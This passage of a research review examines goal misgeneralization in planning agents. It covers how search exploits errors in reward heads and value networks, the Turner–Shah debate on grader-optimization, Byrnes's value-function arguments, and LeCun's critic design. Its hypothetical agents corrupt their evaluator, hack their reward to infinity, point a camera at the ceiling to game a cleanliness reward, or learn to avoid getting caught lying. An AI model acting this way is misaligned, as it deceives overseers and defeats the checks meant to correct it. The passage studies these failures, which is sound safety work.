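Their premise that some error always remains is hard to dispute, but it gives the argument little support. The predictor in the normal example has plenty of error, yet its planner gains from every increase in the search budget. The effect of search depends on whether the errors are independent of the true values, and a proxy concept gives specific grounds to worry that they are not. A predictor that scores walls instead of prizes makes its largest overestimates on plans that reach a wall and miss the prize, so its errors depend on whether a plan reaches the prize, which also determines the plan's true value.

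## Theory: how errors in reward heads, value networks and policies differ

Either the reward head or the value network can learn to score walls above prizes, but the harm depends on which one makes this error and on how far ahead the planner searches.

### How depth divides the score

A planner that looks $H$ steps ahead scores a plan with the same kind of sum as MuZero's backup:

$$\hat G_H = \hat r(s_0) + \gamma\,\hat r(s_1) + \cdots + \gamma^{H-1}\,\hat r(s_{H-1}) + \gamma^H\,\hat V(s_H)$$

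where the hats mark predictions. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value network's weight $\gamma^H$ is 0.95 at a depth of 5, 0.61 at 50 and 0.13 at 200. If every step paid a reward of 1, every state would be worth 100, and the value network would supply 95 of those 100 points at a depth of 5 but only 13 at a depth of 200. The reward head would supply the rest. Deeper search therefore moves the planner's trust from the value network to the reward head.

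Suppose that no reward prediction is off by more than $\varepsilon_r$ and no value by more than $\varepsilon_v$. If the dynamics model is accurate, the plan's score is off by at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_r + \gamma^H \varepsilon_v$$

Looking one step further ahead lowers this limit only if $\varepsilon_v$ is more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ times $\varepsilon_r$, which is 100 times here. This condition is easier to meet than the factor of 100 suggests, because a value adds up rewards over many steps while a reward prediction covers only one.

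A planner decides again at every step, so it can pay for the same error many times. Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots (2020), in *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, proved a limit on how much return an $H$-step planner can lose compared with the best policy. In their limit, the terms for reward and value errors are

$$\frac{2\,\varepsilon_r}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\,\gamma^H \varepsilon_v}{1-\gamma^H}$$

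| Depth | Weight of the value network | Most that a value error of 1 can cost | Most that a reward error of 1 can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 198 | 200 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 39 | 200 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 3.1 | 200 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.3 | 200 |

Deeper search reduces the possible damage from a wrong value network but not from a wrong reward head. The terms for errors in the dynamics model grow with depth. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) and *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025) give a similar bound, in which $\gamma^H$ again multiplies the value error. This bound has no term for reward errors, so it understates the risk of deep search for a planner with a learned reward head.

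Search can correct a value network's error when it reaches the end of the game. Suppose a chess value network overrates a position in which the opponent can force checkmate in four moves. A search that follows those moves to checkmate uses the true result given by the rules, so the overestimate no longer matters. But chess gives no reward before the game ends, and without discounting, the network's estimate keeps a weight of 1 on any line that stops earlier, however long the line is. Searching deeper along such lines helps only if the network judges later positions more accurately than earlier ones. This is why KataGo, a Go program, can still misjudge certain groups of stones after a long search.

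### Wrong goal or wrong forecast

A misgeneralized goal in a value network is hard to define, because a wrong score may come from a wrong goal or from a wrong prediction of what will happen.

Suppose every corridor in training turned a corner and ended at a wall with a prize worth 10, and the level ended there. In a new level, the corridor turns a corner but ends at a bare wall. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value network gives the last cell before the corner a score of 9, although its true value is 0. The network may be scoring walls instead of prizes, or it may score prizes correctly but predict one around the corner, where there always was one in training.

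The two explanations correspond to two parts of a formula. *Reward Bases* writes the value of a state $x$ as

$$V(x) = \sum_y M(x,y)\, r(y)$$

where $M(x,y)$ is the expected number of future visits to state $y$, with later visits discounted. If a network worked with a wrong reward $\hat r$ and a wrong forecast $\hat M$, its error would be

$$\hat V - V = M(\hat r - r) + (\hat M - M)\,\hat r$$

The part of the error with $\hat r - r$ comes from a wrong goal, and the part with $\hat M - M$ comes from a wrong forecast. But the network outputs only $\hat V$, which isn't enough to determine how much of the error comes from each.

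*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, for a fixed policy and fixed dynamics, every value function is correct for exactly one reward that depends on the state, so some goal always fits the network's values. That reward is the state's value minus the discounted value of what comes next. If the network gives 10 to the bare wall, the implied reward is $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$ for the corridor and 10 for the wall, which is a simple goal of reaching walls. If it gives 0 to the bare wall, the implied reward is 9 for the corridor and 0 for the wall. A goal of standing in corridors fits these values perfectly, but a wrong forecast is a much more natural explanation.

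To separate the explanations, an experimenter has to change one ingredient and hold the other fixed. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task in which psychologists do this with human learners. Participants first learned two sequences of three stimuli that led to different rewards. The experimenters then started each sequence from its second stimulus and swapped either the rewards (*reward revaluation*) or the third stimuli (*transition revaluation*). Finally, participants chose between the first stimuli of the two sequences, which they had not seen since the change.

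Similar tests work for the corridor:

- **Testing the goal.** Place the agent at the end of a level, where nothing remains to forecast, and compare the scores of a wall without a prize and a prize without a wall. A network with the right goal gives the higher score to the prize.
- **Testing the forecast.** Keep the network's own scores for final states, but use the true dynamics to find out which final state the corridor leads to. If the corridor's score changes, the forecast was wrong.

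In the second test, a network that only made a wrong forecast gives the bare wall 0, so the corridor's score falls from 9 to $0.9 \times 0 = 0$. A network with the wrong goal gives the bare wall 10, so the corridor's score stays at 9. The second test is equivalent to looking one step deeper with an accurate dynamics model, so search can correct a wrong forecast but not a wrong goal. With a wrong forecast, the planner would turn the corner, see no prize, and plan a route to somewhere else, whereas with a wrong goal it would continue to the wall.

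Some definitions don't make this distinction. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, last revised in January 2026, treats disagreement between a learned value function's estimate of a plan's value and the plan's eventual reward as goal misgeneralization. By that definition, both versions of the corridor network have misgeneralized. Using the term only for wrong goals is more helpful here because a better dynamics model fixes one of the two failures but not the other.

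A reward head leaves less room for confusion because it predicts only one step, while a policy leaves more. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observers cannot divide a policy uniquely into a goal and a method of planning for it, even if they prefer simple explanations. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) assumes that the policy maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, and still finds that for any value function, some reward fits both it and the policy. So when an agent without a planner runs past the coin in CoinRun, its behaviour alone doesn't show what it would have scored highly, or why.

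### When a reward head scores a stepping stone

A state that leads to a prize should have a high value but no reward of its own. If a reward head assigns it one anyway, the planner can count that reward again for every step a plan stays in that state.

Van Roy's Stanford lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), illustrate this with three states. The reward is 0 in a common state, −1 in a stepping stone, and a large $M$ in the goal. Each time the agent tries to leave the common state, it reaches the stepping stone with a small probability $\epsilon$. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, and from the goal it returns to the common state.

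Let $M$ be 100 and $\epsilon$ be 0.01. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Staying on the stepping stone earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Van Roy then makes the reward prediction correct everywhere except on the stepping stone, where it is $M/20$, or 5 here. Under these predictions, staying on the stepping stone earns 5 per step, while a full round earns 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, so the best plan is to stay. The stepping stone's predicted reward is only a twentieth of the goal's, but the agent can collect it on every step and can reach the goal only once per round. The same prediction would do no harm if rounds took fewer than 21 steps. With $\epsilon = 1/15$, for example, a round takes 17 steps and the agent still does better by moving on.

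The mistake can ruin a planner's behaviour even if its value network is perfect. Take the same numbers and a discount factor of 0.99. The true values are then 191.3 for the stepping stone, 194.2 for the goal and 95.1 for the common state. A planner on the stepping stone that looks one step ahead compares

$$\text{move: } 5 + 0.99 \times 194.2 = 197.3 \qquad \text{stay: } 5 + 0.99 \times 191.3 = 194.3$$

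The false reward of 5 appears in both scores, so it cancels out, and the planner moves on to the goal. If it looks two steps ahead, it can also consider staying for one step and then moving:

$$\text{move now: } 5 + 0.99 \times 100 + 0.99^2 \times 95.1 = 197.3$$

$$\text{stay, then move: } 5 + 0.99 \times 5 + 0.99^2 \times 194.2 = 200.3$$

It stays, planning to move on at the next step. At the next step it faces the same comparison and stays again, so it never leaves. One extra step of search turns the best possible behaviour into the worst because the deeper search relies on the reward head twice.

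Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, turned the example into a theorem about *conflation*, the mixing of value into reward. A predicted reward $\hat r$ conflates the true reward $r$ with the optimal value $V_*$ if, after shifting and rescaling, it equals

$$(1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

for some degree $\beta$ above 0 and up to 1. Here $V_*$ measures how much more reward a state leads to than the long-run average. With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a stepping stone scored at $M/20$ corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.06.

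The theorem assumes that, in this three-state environment, the degree of conflation is at least some fixed $\beta_* > 0$ for all $M$ and $\epsilon$. If $M is large enough and \epsilon$ small enough, any policy that maximizes the average predicted reward then earns a true average of −1. The extended version of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this using $\epsilon < \beta_*/3$ and $M > 9/\beta_*^2$. For $\beta_* = 0.1$, this means an $\epsilon$ below about 0.033 and an $M$ above 900. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since the failure in the worked example already occurs at $M = 100$.

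Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures in environments where the agent cannot often revisit highly rewarding states but can easily revisit states with high value and low reward. Their main example is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, an agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover such games and that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings.

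A system that learns rewards from human choices can easily conflate reward with value. People who compare two short clips of behaviour consider what is likely to happen after each clip, but the usual method assumes that they compare only the rewards within the clips. Marklund and colleagues proved that the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant when the system has unlimited data on choices between single steps from the same state, and these choices together link all the states. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes adding an estimate of the final state's value to each clip's score. This method can recover the reward even when people are wrong about what will follow.

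A reward head like MuZero's learns from the rewards that the environment gave, so a stepping stone that the agent often visited in training would have its correct label of −1. The danger is that the head will predict a high reward for a new stepping stone because it resembles states that were rewarded in training. The theorem covers only what happens to an optimizer once this error exists, not how likely the error is.

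Designers can reward progress without this danger by adding $\gamma\Upsilon(s_{t+1}) - \Upsilon(s_t)$ to the reward, where $\Upsilon$ is any score for states. This leaves the best policies unchanged, a result from 1999. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a $\Upsilon$ of 5 for the stepping stone and 0 elsewhere, the agent gains 4.95 when it arrives, loses 0.05 for each step it stays, and loses 5 when it leaves, so it gains nothing by waiting.

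### How errors spread, and how training corrects them

A reward head learns from observed rewards, so its error on one state does not enter the target for another. A value network that learns by bootstrapping uses its own estimates as targets, so its errors spread between states. With a discount factor of 0.99, if it overrates a state by 10, the target for the state one step earlier is too high by 9.9. After fifty such updates, the error has reached the state fifty steps earlier and is still about 6. Many methods also use the value of the best-scoring action in the target, so the optimizer's curse operates during training as well, and overestimates spread more readily than underestimates. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2019) traced much of the instability in learning from fixed data to this process, which starts with actions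 that the data don't contain.

A value network's errors on a few states can ruin the whole policy. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that train on short imagined sequences starting from recorded states. Some states can occur only at the last step of such a sequence. Training uses the value network's estimates for these states to compute targets for other states, but never updates the estimates themselves. In a simple two-dimensional environment with perfect dynamics, Sims and colleagues cut the imagined sequences to 10 steps, a third of a full episode. Performance improved at first. Then the predicted values grew without limit, and the final policy led the agent to an arbitrary state at the edge of its reach, regardless of the rewards. When they supplied correct values for only these last-step states,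 0.4% of the states in training, the problem disappeared.

They also checked whether the reward predictions had caused a similar explosion in predicted values on a simulated walking robot. The predicted rewards would have had to be around 100 million to produce values that large. The predicted rewards stayed below 10, no higher than the true rewards, so the error was in the value predictions.

Imagined states that don't exist can do similar damage. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2024) describes a grid world with a border that the agent cannot enter. A learned dynamics model may wrongly predict that a step west from the edge leads into the border. The agent has no experience there, so the value network's score is arbitrary, and if the score is high, bootstrapping makes walking into the border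 look attractive. The agent can't correct the score because it can never visit the state.

When the agent can visit an overrated state, acting on the error helps to correct it. An agent that overrates an action takes it, receives less reward than predicted, and trains on the difference. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) call this *corrective feedback* in *DisCor*. It works well for predictors that learn from true outcomes, as a reward head does. A planner's search speeds up the correction because it leads the agent to whatever the reward head overrates most.

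Value networks that bootstrap don't reliably become more accurate in the states the agent visits most. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a tree with seven states in which only the four at the bottom give rewards. The agent passes through the top on every attempt but visits any particular bottom state less often. While the values at the bottom are wrong, each visit to the top trains the network on a wrong target. The network also treats some states alike, so these updates can corrupt values that were already correct. In their experiments on small environments, there were long periods when the value error tended to grow in the states the agent visited more.

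Even a reward head can learn only from situations that occur in training. If every wall in training has a prize beside it, an agent that seeks walls always gets the reward it predicts, however hard it searches. The prediction fails in deployment, when a wall has no prize. The weights are usually frozen by then, so the reward head gives the next wall the same high score. Search still finds the states that the predictor overrates, but it no longer helps to correct the predictor.

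### Better dynamics with a wrong reward head

Improving the other parts of the planner may not help. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider an agent that plans with learned dynamics and reward models. A better dynamics model would probably make the agent more competent in new situations. But if the reward model is systematically biased, they argue, it could also increase goal misgeneralization, because the agent would pursue the wrong goal more competently.

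A better dynamics model can make a planner's results worse when the reward head is wrong. In the earlier worked example, the proxy plan has a score of 8 but a true value of −5. Suppose a planner with a rough dynamics model reaches its chosen destination 30% of the time and otherwise ends up somewhere worth 0. If it aims for the proxy plan, the true value it gets averages −1.5. With a better model, it arrives 90% of the time and averages −4.5. If the reward head were right and the destination were worth 8, the same improvement would raise the average from 2.4 to 7.2.

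The argument holds only if the wrong destination is worse than where the planner would end up by wandering. If the wall were merely worthless, better dynamics would bring the planner to it more reliably without making the outcome worse. Better dynamics may also help a planner with a value network, because they correct wrong forecasts. Ngo and colleagues offer the argument as an intuition and didn't test it. Their example of a real planner is PlaNet, which adds up predicted rewards over its imagined sequences, so a biased reward model would affect every step of every plan.

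When Sims and colleagues replaced the learned dynamics model of a leading method with the true dynamics, its score on one walking-robot task fell from 115 to 8, although scores on some other tasks barely changed. The method had been subtracting a penalty wherever its dynamics model was uncertain, which happened to hold down the inflated values at the edge states. With perfect dynamics, the penalty was zero and the values exploded. The agent failed because its value network broke down in training, so the result is not evidence that agents do worse when they plan more competently towards a fixed wrong goal.

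An error in the policy prior affects search differently from an error in the reward head or value network, because the prior doesn't score states and so gives search no overestimates to select. If the prior favours the wall but the reward head and value network favour the prize, a larger search budget usually lets the planner override the prior, unless the prior makes the right action so improbable that the search never tries it. More search also overrides a prior that correctly favours the prize when the reward head and value network favour the wall.

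| Part | What it learns | How an error shows | What search does to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward head | the reward paid at a single step | the next reward differs from the prediction | relies on it at more steps as depth grows; finds the states it overrates |
| Value network | total future reward, often partly from its own later predictions | the return falls short, perhaps many steps later, because of a wrong goal or a wrong forecast | gives it less weight as depth grows, if there is discounting, but selects the end states it overrates; corrects it only if the rewards along the way are right |
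| Policy | which action to take, or, for a policy prior, which action the search chose | only in behaviour, since it predicts no reward | can overrule it, for better if the scores are right and for worse if they are wrong |

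## Arguments about agent design: must a planner exploit its own evaluator?

If search finds whatever a predictor overrates, designers can try to build a predictor without errors that search can exploit, or an agent that doesn't aim for high scores. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that only the second approach makes sense. Rohin Shah, who was first author on *Goal Misgeneralization*, replied that the second approach leads back to the same problem.

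### Turner's case against graders

Turner criticizes a design in which an *actor* proposes plans and a *grader* evaluates them. Suppose the designers want as many diamonds as possible. They build a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan would produce, and they train an actor to find plans that the grader rates highly. Even if this training works perfectly, Turner argues, the actor's goal is high ratings, not diamonds. A plan that makes diamonds can get a high rating, but so can a plan that misleads the grader, and the actor will prefer the misleading plan if it is rated higher.

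Turner calls this *grader-optimization*. It can happen without tampering with a physical device. For example, if the grading rule were how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan after thinking about it for a while, the actor would look for plans that Einstein would overrate. Turner doesn't object to grades during training. Rewarding an agent whenever it touches a diamond changes how the agent behaves, but doesn't necessarily make it seek the reward.

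His alternative is an agent that values diamonds directly. He compares two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. *Evaluation-child* cares only about doing what his mother would judge to be hard work, so he gains from any way of misleading her. *Value-child* cares about working hard. When his friends start discussing a video game before class, he predicts that he'll be distracted in mathematics and finds an excuse to walk away. Value-child also compares plans, but not for the sake of a high rating. By the same reasoning, a person whose only aim in life is to find the plan they would rate as most fun is a grader-optimizer, but a person who thinks of five things to do with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not.

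*Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* (Turner, 2022) argues that an agent's values can be somewhat wrong without disaster because they direct its search, so the search isn't working against them, but that a grader has to be right about every plan the actor might find. Turner expects that two diamond fanatics, one who prefers pink stones and one who prefers white, would both still make diamonds if they became superintelligent. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. He allows exceptions for very small sets of actions and for graders that simply approve a short list of plans.

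The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and Turner argues that, in the limit, one badly overrated plan is enough to ruin the result. Existing planners are far from that limit. Some Atari games have 18 possible actions, which gives about 1.9 million five-step plans, and MuZero's 50 simulations per move can easily miss a rare overrated one. Whether a planner finds its predictor's worst error therefore depends on how it searches. Turner's percentages are personal judgements about future systems.

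### Does the problem return inside the agent?

Shah observes that a useful AI's plans must be strongly selected for something. The risk in a grader design is that the agent fools the grader, and in Turner's design it is that the agent's values differ from the intended ones. To illustrate the second risk, Shah imagines an "almost-value-child" who values challenges that require hard work, and so enrols in ever harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

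Training an agent to hold a value can go wrong in the same way as training a grader. If designers mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward the agent for it, they strengthen its tendency to make pictures. If they reward thoughts about making pretty, transparent rocks, the agent may later fill the universe with clear quartz instead of diamonds.

Turner answered that values are influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. An agent that lost one of them, such as a habit of adding diamonds to a plan whenever this is easy, would make fewer diamonds in some situations but wouldn't turn against diamonds. Shah agreed that a missing value may do little harm, but said the danger comes from a value that favours the wrong thing, because the agent then uses all its planning ability to pursue that thing. The CoinRun agents support Shah, since they ran past the coin even though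 they consulted no grader when they acted.

The two also disagreed about what counts as a grader. Turner had sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds. It repeatedly proposes changes to a plan, predicts the consequences with a world model, and keeps the changes that its diamond evaluator scores higher. Shah thought this looked like a standard planner with a grader inside. Their discussion led to a narrower distinction between an agent that scores a plan by the diamonds it expects the plan to produce and one that scores a plan by what it expects its evaluator to output later. Shah gave the example of a plan to study the evaluator and trigger a numerical error that makes it output infinity. The first agent would reject this plan because it produces no diamonds, but the second might carry it out.

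Here is a made-up choice between three plans:

| Plan | Real diamonds | Predicted diamonds | Predicted later output of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make diamonds | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Corrupt the evaluator | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Make quartz, which the evaluator mistakes for diamond | 0 | 500 | 500 |

An agent that maximizes the last column corrupts the evaluator, while one that maximizes predicted diamonds makes quartz, so neither produces diamonds. Turner's distinction rules out the second plan, corrupting the evaluator, but leaves the third, making quartz, which is the plan that goal misgeneralization produces. MuZero and TD-MPC resemble the agent that maximizes predicted diamonds. They score imagined futures and don't plan to influence their own reward heads, but they still select whatever those heads overrate.

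Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of hypothetical AI systems that learn the way brains do, raised a similar point with Turner. He said it is almost a tautology that people do what strikes them as a good idea, but only a hedonist makes plans in order to feel that something is a good idea. Turner replied that he had never meant to deny the tautology, and that grader-optimization means that the actor optimizes mainly or only the grader's output.

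### Can an agent avoid plans that fool it?

Turner also argues in *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences* that an agent able to think about its own thinking will try to avoid plans that fool its values, because being fooled would leave it with less of what it values. This argument would cover the quartz plan too. Charles Foster, another participant, pointed out that a simple planner considers what would happen if it carried out a given plan, but never what would happen if it chose plans by a given method. An agent that also considered its method could predict that listing every plan and taking the highest-scoring one would produce a plan that fools it, and it would choose a different method.

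To act on this, the agent needs some sign that a score is wrong. The scores in the earlier example with proxy plans don't provide one, because they keep rising while the chosen plans get worse. The agent would need a record of plans that scored well but turned out badly, a second predictor that disagrees, or a person who tells it. A planner like MuZero, with fixed weights and one reward head, has no other representation of its goal to check the score against.

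Shah made the same point with an agent that values diamonds and finds a cheaper way to manufacture them, at the cost of some impurities. The agent must decide whether the product is still diamond. Even a tiny saving matters across a fleet of factories, so it has a strong incentive to examine its concept of diamond closely. In effect, its search for efficiency is also a search for errors in that concept. If the concept is "pretty, transparent rock", reflection won't reveal a mistake, because by the agent's own standard there isn't one. Byrnes likewise argues that what the programmer calls an exploit may look to the agent like a brilliant new idea. Turner replied to Shah that an agent might stumble on such a plan, but an agent that acts on its values tries to avoid these plans, while a grader-optimizer looks for them. This difference matters only if the agent can recognize the error in a plan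 like the quartz one.

Wei Dai, another critic, doubted that ordinary thinking is as safe as Turner suggests. People invent destructive ideologies and fall into cults without searching all possible plans. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as that society does, and so might find as many dangerous ideas. Turner responded that much of the harm comes from other people who design ideas to win followers, and that he usually considers at most three plans. But he raised his estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are.

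Suppose that one plan in 1,000 fools the agent, as in the earlier example. An agent that considers three random plans per decision encounters such a plan in 0.3% of its decisions, compared with 63% for an agent that considers 1,000. Over 1,000 decisions, however, the agent that considers three has a 95% chance of encountering at least one. A narrow search is therefore much safer when single mistakes are tolerable, but only a little safer when one mistake is fatal. Shah adds that the few plans an agent considers aren't random. Some process generates them, and the calculation doesn't account for which plans that process tends to produce.

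### Byrnes on learned value functions

Byrnes accepts that a capable agent will have an evaluator and asks how its scores come to differ from what the designers wanted. His hypothetical agent has a *thought generator*, which proposes plans using a world model, and a learned value function, which scores them. A reward function written by programmers supplies the true rewards. *Outer alignment* means that this reward function matches the designers' intentions. *The technical alignment problem* uses *inner alignment* to mean that the value function's score for a plan matches the reward that would eventually follow from it.

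Byrnes pictures the value function as something like a large table that assigns good or bad associations to the parts of a thought and adds them up. The thought of fetching candy gets points for eating candy and loses points for standing up while tired, and the total determines whether the agent gets up. Such a function can score a plan that nobody has tried, because it already has associations for some of the parts. But those parts can have new results when combined. Byrnes concludes that the value function is least reliable for judging new ideas, which is where intelligence is most useful.

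The rewards are also consistent with more than one value function. If an agent loses reward each time someone catches it lying, it could learn a value function that penalizes lying or one that penalizes getting caught. Both give the same scores in training, but only the first penalizes a plan for a lie that nobody will discover.

A value function that agrees perfectly with reward isn't safe either. If the agent could hack its own reward function and set its reward to infinity, a fully accurate value function would rate that plan above all others, and the agent would carry it out. An inaccurate value function might prevent this, but the agent would then, by definition, not be inner-aligned. Byrnes therefore stops treating inner alignment as the aim and asks whether each change to the value function brings it closer to what the designers intended.

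### Under- and over-sculpting

Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, treats this as a question of when the value function should stop learning. The agent has two learning processes, one that improves its knowledge of the world and one that adjusts, or "sculpts", its desires to fit the reward function. The first has to continue if the agent is to do anything important, but designers could pause the second.

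A cleaning robot might earn reward whenever its camera shows no dirt. If its desires stop changing early, it may value something that merely accompanied clean floors in training, such as the sound of a broom. If they keep changing, it may learn that pointing the camera at the ceiling earns as much reward as sweeping. Byrnes associates goal misgeneralization with desires that go wrong because they weren't updated, and specification gaming with desires that were updated to fit a flawed reward.

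Whether the second half of the dilemma applies depends on the flaw. In CoinRun the reward is correct, so an agent that kept learning would find that reaching the end of the level earns nothing and would have to change. It would fail some attempts while learning this, which hardly matters in a game. Goal misgeneralization in the strict sense, which follows training on correct reward, is therefore only a problem of under-sculpting. The full dilemma applies when designers can't write a reward that remains correct under every plan the agent might try, as Byrnes believes is the case for powerful agents in the real world.

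Byrnes doubts that stopping all updates at some fixed time in between would work, because the value function may learn the wrong concept first. He expects an aversion to getting caught misleading people to develop before an aversion to misleading them, because getting caught is closely tied to their visible annoyance. A reader of his post objected that the terms "under" and "over" suggest a safe middle, when an agent can have both problems at once.

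Byrnes is more hopeful about pausing updates selectively, which he suspects is how human compassion works. On his hypothesis, the brain learns to recognize other people's feelings when they are physically present and stops updating what it has learned when they are absent. That would explain why most people don't gradually learn to betray friends who aren't there to react.

But an AI whose desire no longer changes still has to apply it to new situations. If designers found the concept of "human flourishing" inside an AI and fixed it as the goal, the AI would eventually face choices that fit some parts of the concept and violate others. A person would consult their own moral reactions, but an AI without them would have to extend the concept in some other way. Byrnes expects this to lead to blatant mistakes, although he calls his view a "vibe" and not a crisp argument.

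Another reader objected that language models such as Claude already reason well about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions learned from text and later training. Byrnes answered that this ability comes mainly from imitating human writing, and that he expects future systems to depend less on imitation. For that reason, he still mostly excludes today's language models from his argument in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (Byrnes, 2026), which he directs at agents that choose their actions by reinforcement learning and search.

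### Goals in the part that proposes plans

A critic of Byrnes argued that the thought generator, which proposes plans, could be more dangerous than the value function, which scores them. In the critic's view, most of the agent's abilities come from the thought generator, which could develop goals of its own and present plans in a form that the simpler value function rates highly. The agent could then pursue those goals even if the reward function were right and the value function were accurate about everything it could detect.

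Byrnes thought a second planner was unlikely to form inside the world model. Programmers would design the world model to search for plausible descriptions of the world, which is a much narrower search than one over all possible programs, and a second planner would be a very inefficient way to get abilities the agent already has. He also thought designers could easily reduce the risk. In his view, the main failure is still the ordinary one, in which each part does its job but the resulting plan is bad.

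The critic then proposed a more gradual route that needs no deception. The agent asks itself what its goals are, and because this leads to better plans, the value function learns to score such thoughts highly. Next, the agent learns to predict how well each plan serves its stated goals. If these predictions prove more accurate than the value function's own scores, the value function learns to copy them. Goals stored as beliefs in the world model now steer the agent, and they may generalize differently from the original scores. Byrnes had already rejected the idea of a value function that comes to rely on another part of the agent. In his view, thoughts about goals get their scores from past rewards like any other thoughts, so the value function still determines the outcome.

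MuZero's policy prior has little opportunity to develop a separate aim, because it only learns to imitate the search's choices. It is easier to imagine a separate aim developing gradually in an agent that can describe its goals and reason about them, but the arguments on both sides rest on intuition about how such an agent would develop.

### LeCun's trainable critic

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and chair of AMI Labs, sees planning as a source of safety. He said at a Brown University event that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the results of their actions, and that this might be dangerous (Brown University, 2026). His 2024 lecture slides call for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports his view that future systems will pursue explicit objectives with built-in guardrails, and that careful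 engineering can make them safe, much as it has made aircraft safe.

LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes an agent that uses a world model to search for actions with a low predicted cost. An *intrinsic cost* module measures the agent's immediate discomfort, which can come from a low battery or the sight of a person in pain. Programmers fix this module in advance, and learning can't change it. A *trainable critic* predicts future intrinsic cost, so it acts as a value network with the sign reversed.

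Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argued that this design has to generalize correctly twice. LeCun's paper doesn't specify how the intrinsic cost would recognize joy or pain in people, so Byrnes supposed that designers train a network on people's ratings of video frames, such as whether someone nearby is in pain, and then freeze it. This network has to score scenes unlike any that the raters saw. The agent might enjoy films of happy people, start to edit its own, and find that certain strange textures score extraordinarily well.

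The critic also has to generalize, from past costs to the costs of plans the agent has never tried. If it wrongly predicts an unusually low cost for some bizarre plan, the agent's search for good plans will favor that plan. Byrnes calls both problems adversarial, with the agent itself as the adversary. Only the critic's error is goal misgeneralization in the strict sense, because the frozen network is part of what defines the agent's reward. Fixing the intrinsic cost in advance doesn't prevent the critic's errors, because the critic has to keep learning to be useful.

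One commenter objected that the intrinsic cost would receive the world model's internal representation rather than raw video, which might make unfamiliar scenes easier to judge. Byrnes replied that this could reduce that difficulty but not remove it, and that it creates a new problem because the representation changes as the world model learns, while the intrinsic cost is supposed to stay the same.

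Leventov (2023), in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposed an "Altruism Controller" to monitor how much of each plan's score comes from concern for people and how much from the agent's own needs. Saving power might reasonably dominate the planning of an arm movement, but not the planning of a whole day among people. When the balance looked unusual for the situation, the controller would make the agent reconsider. Leventov conceded that the controller could fail unexpectedly. It is also poorly suited to catching the critic's errors, because a plan wrongly rated as very good for people would show a high share of concern for people and might raise no alarm. To catch such errors, he suggested extra critics trained to check whether a plan reflects sound ethics, science and reasoning. A commenter replied that even if only one person's opinion of sound reasoning mattered,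 it wouldn't be clear what code to write.

### Observations that would separate the positions

Turner and Shah came to agree on much of the mechanism and disagreed mainly about how hard each design is to build. By Turner's summary, he thought it very, very hard to build a grader-optimizer as intended and moderately hard or hard to build an agent that acts on its values, while Shah thought both were hard. A fair comparison would train a planner and a policy on the same feedback, then test both in an environment where the proxy and the reward diverge. If Turner is right, the planner will do worse as its search budget grows. If the policy does just as badly without search, most of the damage came from what training instilled, as Shah maintains.

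The argument about reflection needs a different test. Without training an agent further, an experimenter could show it a record of its own predictor repeatedly overrating plans with a certain feature, then see whether the agent stops choosing such plans or shortens its search. Either result would support Turner's claim that agents can protect their own values. To test Shah's quartz case, the experimenter would withhold the record and see whether the agent notices the problem by itself.

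To study Byrnes's dilemma, researchers could train a value function on a reward with a known flaw and save copies during training. They would test each copy in two settings, one where a proxy no longer correlates with the reward and one where the agent can exploit the flaw. A copy that passed both tests would show that a good stopping point exists, at least in that environment. If every copy failed at least one test, selective updates would be worth trying next.

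LeCun's design makes it easiest to tell which part caused a failure, because its parts are distinct. If the intrinsic cost is correct and the dynamics model is accurate, any harmful plan the agent prefers must come from the critic or from a search that missed a better plan. Running the same search with true future costs in place of the critic's predictions would show which of the two was responsible.

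## Experiments on what learned critics and reward models respond to

To find out what a predictor has learned, researchers can change its input and see how its score changes, or train a new agent on its scores and see what that agent does. Most of the predictors they have tested this way belonged to agents that don't plan.

### The CoinRun critic

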